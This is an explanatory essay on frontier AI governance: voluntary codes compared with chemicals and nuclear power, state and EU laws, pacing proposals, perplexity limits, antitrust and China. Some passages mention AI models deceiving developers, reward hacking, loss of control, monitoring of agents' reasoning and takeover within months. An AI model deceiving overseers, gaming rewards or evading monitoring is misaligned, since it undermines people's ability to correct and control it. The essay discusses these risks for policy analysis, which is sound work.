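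The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes Wang's warning to former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

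The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and an employee can sincerely care about safety and still break a rule. But OpenAI is asking people to trust an investigation that nobody outside the company has read, and it could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent person read it.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. Two weeks later, METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system, and in November OpenAI agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run. The effect on staff is harder to observe. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague dismissed have a reason to say less to the next evaluator.

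### What worked in chemicals and nuclear power

Some older industries have had voluntary codes long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a code for handling chemicals more safely. The industry's main trade association made its members adopt the code, but at first it did not require outside audits or set explicit penalties for members that ignored the code.

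*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared these members with other chemical companies. US law required factories to report their toxic releases, so King and Lenox could adjust each factory's releases for toxicity and compare them with those of similar-sized factories in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the code's reputation without following it.

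The comparison with non-members matters more than the trend among members. Suppose members cut their releases by 40% over ten years while non-members cut theirs by 45%. The association could truthfully advertise the 40% cut, but there would be no sign that the code had worked. Companies chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Even so, this evidence is better than any available for the AI industry. A comparable study would need a measure of harm that every developer had to report, both before and after some of them signed a code.

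Nuclear power has a more encouraging history. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities, then rates the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

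Peer pressure through the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), was sometimes not enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's leadership changed. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, but nobody can say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time and every utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

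The two cases suggest five conditions that help self-regulation work:

| Condition | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, through toxic releases | Yes, for example through emergency shutdowns | Hardly, because companies discover and report most incidents themselves |
| Inspectors see inside | Not required | Yes | At Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation |
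| Failure has a price | No explicit penalty | Insurance premiums and pressure from other chief executives | Mainly bad publicity |
| All the companies take part | No | Yes | No |
| A regulator enforces safety if the industry doesn't | Not the code itself | Yes | Only in part |

The AI industry has made the most progress on inspection, although Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own inspectors. Governments also have some power over AI companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. But the department acted under export controls, for national security reasons, not because Anthropic had broken a safety promise.

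The largest difference is competition. Most American utilities of the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their reactors. An AI company that shows a rival how it works may help that rival overtake it, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. An accident also may not unite the AI industry as Three Mile Island united the nuclear industry, because customers who lose confidence in one chatbot can switch to another. Inspectors from rival companies would therefore be a poor choice for AI, and evaluators such as METR are a better fit.

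INPO was useful even though it kept its plant reports from the public. Chief executives and insurers learned the ratings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could read the reports. Anthropic's redactions would matter less if someone with the power to raise the company's costs or stop a training run had read the evidence that METR could not publish.

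## When do law or an agreed pace replace voluntary codes?

From January 2027, three US states will require the largest AI developers to do much of what they had only promised to do, such as publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may build a stronger model. The heads of the leading laboratories have supported such limits since September 2026, but no law or binding agreement sets them. An agreement between competitors could be illegal, and President Trump opposes a slowdown.

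### How a promise becomes a duty

A voluntary practice tends to become law in stages. One company adopts it, competitors copy it or promise to, and legislators then require it of every company above a certain size. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

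| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus audit results |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
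| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Under these laws, a frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Illinois goes furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state to require independent safety audits. Developers there also have only 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives at imminent risk. The law builds on voluntary practice, since a developer can meet its duty to report on a new model with the system card it already publishes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In New York,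 the Department of Financial Services supervises developers and can write detailed rules as well as enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The requirements can therefore change without a new statute.

The fines under these laws are tiny for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes. California also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a developer could dispute whether it had to report a similar one.

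The other weakness is that each company writes the framework it must follow. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law and keeps another as its real policy. A promise is therefore legally binding only while the company keeps it in the framework written for the law.

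The EU can impose much larger penalties. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that, for companies that signed the voluntary EU code of practice, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

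The table shows how far this process has gone for five practices.

| Practice | Voluntary form | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic's 2023 policy, then the Seoul commitments | All three states |
| Reporting on a model at release | System cards | All three states |
| Reporting serious incidents | The G7's Hiroshima code | All three states and the EU |
| Outside audits | Reviews by METR and others, at a company's invitation | Illinois, from 2028 |
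| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic's 2023 policy | None of the three states |

Legislators have mostly written into law the practices that companies kept. Companies weakened or dropped the promise to pause, which would also have required the greatest sacrifice from them.

### Washington's voluntary alternative

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to ensure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will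 use. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, as saying it was "no substitute for hard law".

The accord could still lead to law, because its text states that legislating the four steps may make sense. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by applying the state-law model nationally and adding a power to order an emergency shutdown. But it would also permanently bar states from regulating the same matters, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2*. No state could then step in if the federal official in charge of enforcement did nothing.

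### Buying time between generations

These duties all concern what a developer does with each model, whereas proposals to control the pace of development concern how soon the next one arrives. The idea predates the current debate. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place.

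In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,200. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools have to come first because a company that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have done the same.

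In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, one of which is to have outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the other two as common standards and limits among companies in democracies, followed by coordination between governments worldwide. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

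On 30 November he said he wants Congress to require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts work on safety and security.

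A simple calculation shows what a wait does. Suppose a new model would make research v times as fast as the model before it. During a wait of w days, researchers carry on at the old speed, so if the project lasts longer than the wait, the next model arrives late by:

delay = w × (1 − 1/v)

| How much faster research becomes | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 15 days |
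| 2 times | 7 days | 38 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

The wait slows research only slightly while people do most of the work, and much more once AI does. It also directly limits a runaway process. If each generation needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The exemption is harder to police, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the developer decides how to classify it.

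### A limit based on prediction

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. They wrote that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

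Such a limit needs a measure that works for every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and comes from the same penalty that developers use in pretraining. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

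perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The table converts the figures Pachocki gives, which OpenAI measured on its internal code. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
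|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large gains in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki thinks this is a reason to set limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A fall in perplexity is a sign that new abilities may appear, including ones that tests for known dangers would miss because nobody has thought of them. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they have a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

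He also admits that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's own chart, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

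A limit on perplexity could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. That might make models less safe, given the risk of reward hacking. And a developer could game the measure, for example by training on text that closely resembles the test set.

Even honest companies' scores would be hard to compare. Suppose one company's software divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token, for a total penalty of 700. Another company's software divides the same passage into 800 longer tokens. If its model predicts the passage equally well, its log-perplexity is 700/800, or 0.875, so the model seems much weaker. Dividing the penalty by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared set of text that none of them had trained on. Perplexity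 is therefore more promising as an early warning alongside other tests than as the only limit.

### What one company can achieve alone

Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, a small slowdown made without an agreement, and will extend the delay if its safety work is not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

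Anthropic's delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because its competitors did not have to stop. If the leading company would have built a dangerous model in June and the next company in August, even a permanent halt by the leader would postpone the danger by at most about two months. A delay by one company is therefore worthwhile mainly for what that company fixes in the meantime. To postpone the danger by a year, all the companies within a year of the frontier would have to slow down.

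Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

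OpenAI says it too paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". It says it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. An enforceable law changes the incentives because a company that defects faces a penalty. Embedded evaluators could help by shortening the time a company can cheat before its rivals find out.

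### Regulation as a moat

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if they are worried, and stop asking for rules. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He wrote that they already have good commercial reasons for caution, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous product-liability claims. If they insist on getting their preferred rules first, he will regard this as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

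He repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but which do not suit the many small, customised models that businesses use (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, over which US airlines gained so much influence that it never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The column also questions METR's independence, because investors in Anthropic fund much of the AI safety movement.

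History is a good reason to take this argument seriously, but it applies better to some proposals than others. The three state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts almost every start-up from those duties. Amodei wants companies to remain fully liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter ones. A company seeking legal protection would normally ask for the reverse. The danger would grow if Congress required every developer to have a licence, especially if it let the largest companies choose the evaluators.

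Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access still depends on company policy. That supports part of Sacks' complaint about independence, though one remedy is a law that gives evaluators a right of access.

Sacks' advice to go ahead works best if each of the two leaders can slow down without worrying about the other. If they can't, they need an agreement, which creates a legal problem.

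### When caution looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own product for any reason, and several companies may independently make the same choice. But if they agree to hold back better products, a court may treat the agreement much like an agreement to limit supply. An agreement on how to test models is easier to defend, because it need not restrict what anyone sells.

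Amodei wrote in his September essay that antitrust law made it helpful for the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to enable them. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. The Townhall column treats Amodei's request as evidence of regulatory capture, because he wants the government present while competitors discuss how fast each will move. Companies that publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement, but legal doubt alone could make their lawyers reluctant to let engineers discuss limits with a rival.

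Regulators could reduce the doubt by publishing guidance on what information companies may safely exchange, such as test methods and incident reports. Guidance would probably not be enough to protect a private agreement to delay training, because customers could still sue. A waiting period set by law would avoid most of the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

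### The race with China

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

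How much delays would hurt the US depends on how far ahead its companies are and how much of that lead each delay uses up. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day wait would set each generation back by 38 days, and a six-month lead would last about five generations. That assumes Chinese companies keep their own pace. They might speed up by copying American models, or slow down if they rely on those models.

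Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. He supports tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to protect that lead. These controls may make his last step, an agreement on pace, harder to achieve, because China has less reason to join one with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

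The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would make China a partner from an early stage. The United States and China would jointly regulate AI and pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the politics as close to a fairy tale, but notes that the plan still forecasts unprecedented economic growth because businesses have barely begun to use existing AI.

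### Too little, too late?

Other critics think Amodei and Altman are asking for far too little. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments, but doubts that legislators could write a requirement that would stop a determined company from complying only on paper. The plan doesn't make clear who decides what an assessment must contain and whether it is good enough. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

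Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. On that view, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation is far too short, and any law that takes a year to pass will come too late. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees also want to stop training more powerful models entirely, Ya Libnan reports. However, most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months, according to Mother Jones.

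The case for a pause depends heavily on these dates, but also on what the pause would achieve. Researchers can use a fixed delay to repair known faults, as Anthropic did. If nobody knows how to control much stronger systems, no fixed delay is enough, and a rule that ends when developers meet a safety standard makes more sense. OpenAI has proposed a rule of this kind, but nobody has yet agreed on the measure, the limit or the safeguards that would allow a company to meet the standard.

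### A global pact on human control

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact built on the single principle that humans must always control AI. Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments on it.

Almost any government can endorse that principle, but by itself it sets no waiting period or limit on AI capabilities. To apply it to a company that uses AI to build AI, governments would have to agree on which steps a person must approve and who may inspect the work. Disclosure and outside checks would be easier to agree on, because some places have already turned voluntary practices in these areas into law, and governments could extend those rules.

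Semafor reports that China's top diplomat has said Beijing is speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation. Governments may therefore also have to agree on which forum to use. A global pact could spare companies from conflicting national rules. But international agreements usually rely on each government to carry them out, so even a successful pact would need laws in the countries where frontier developers work.
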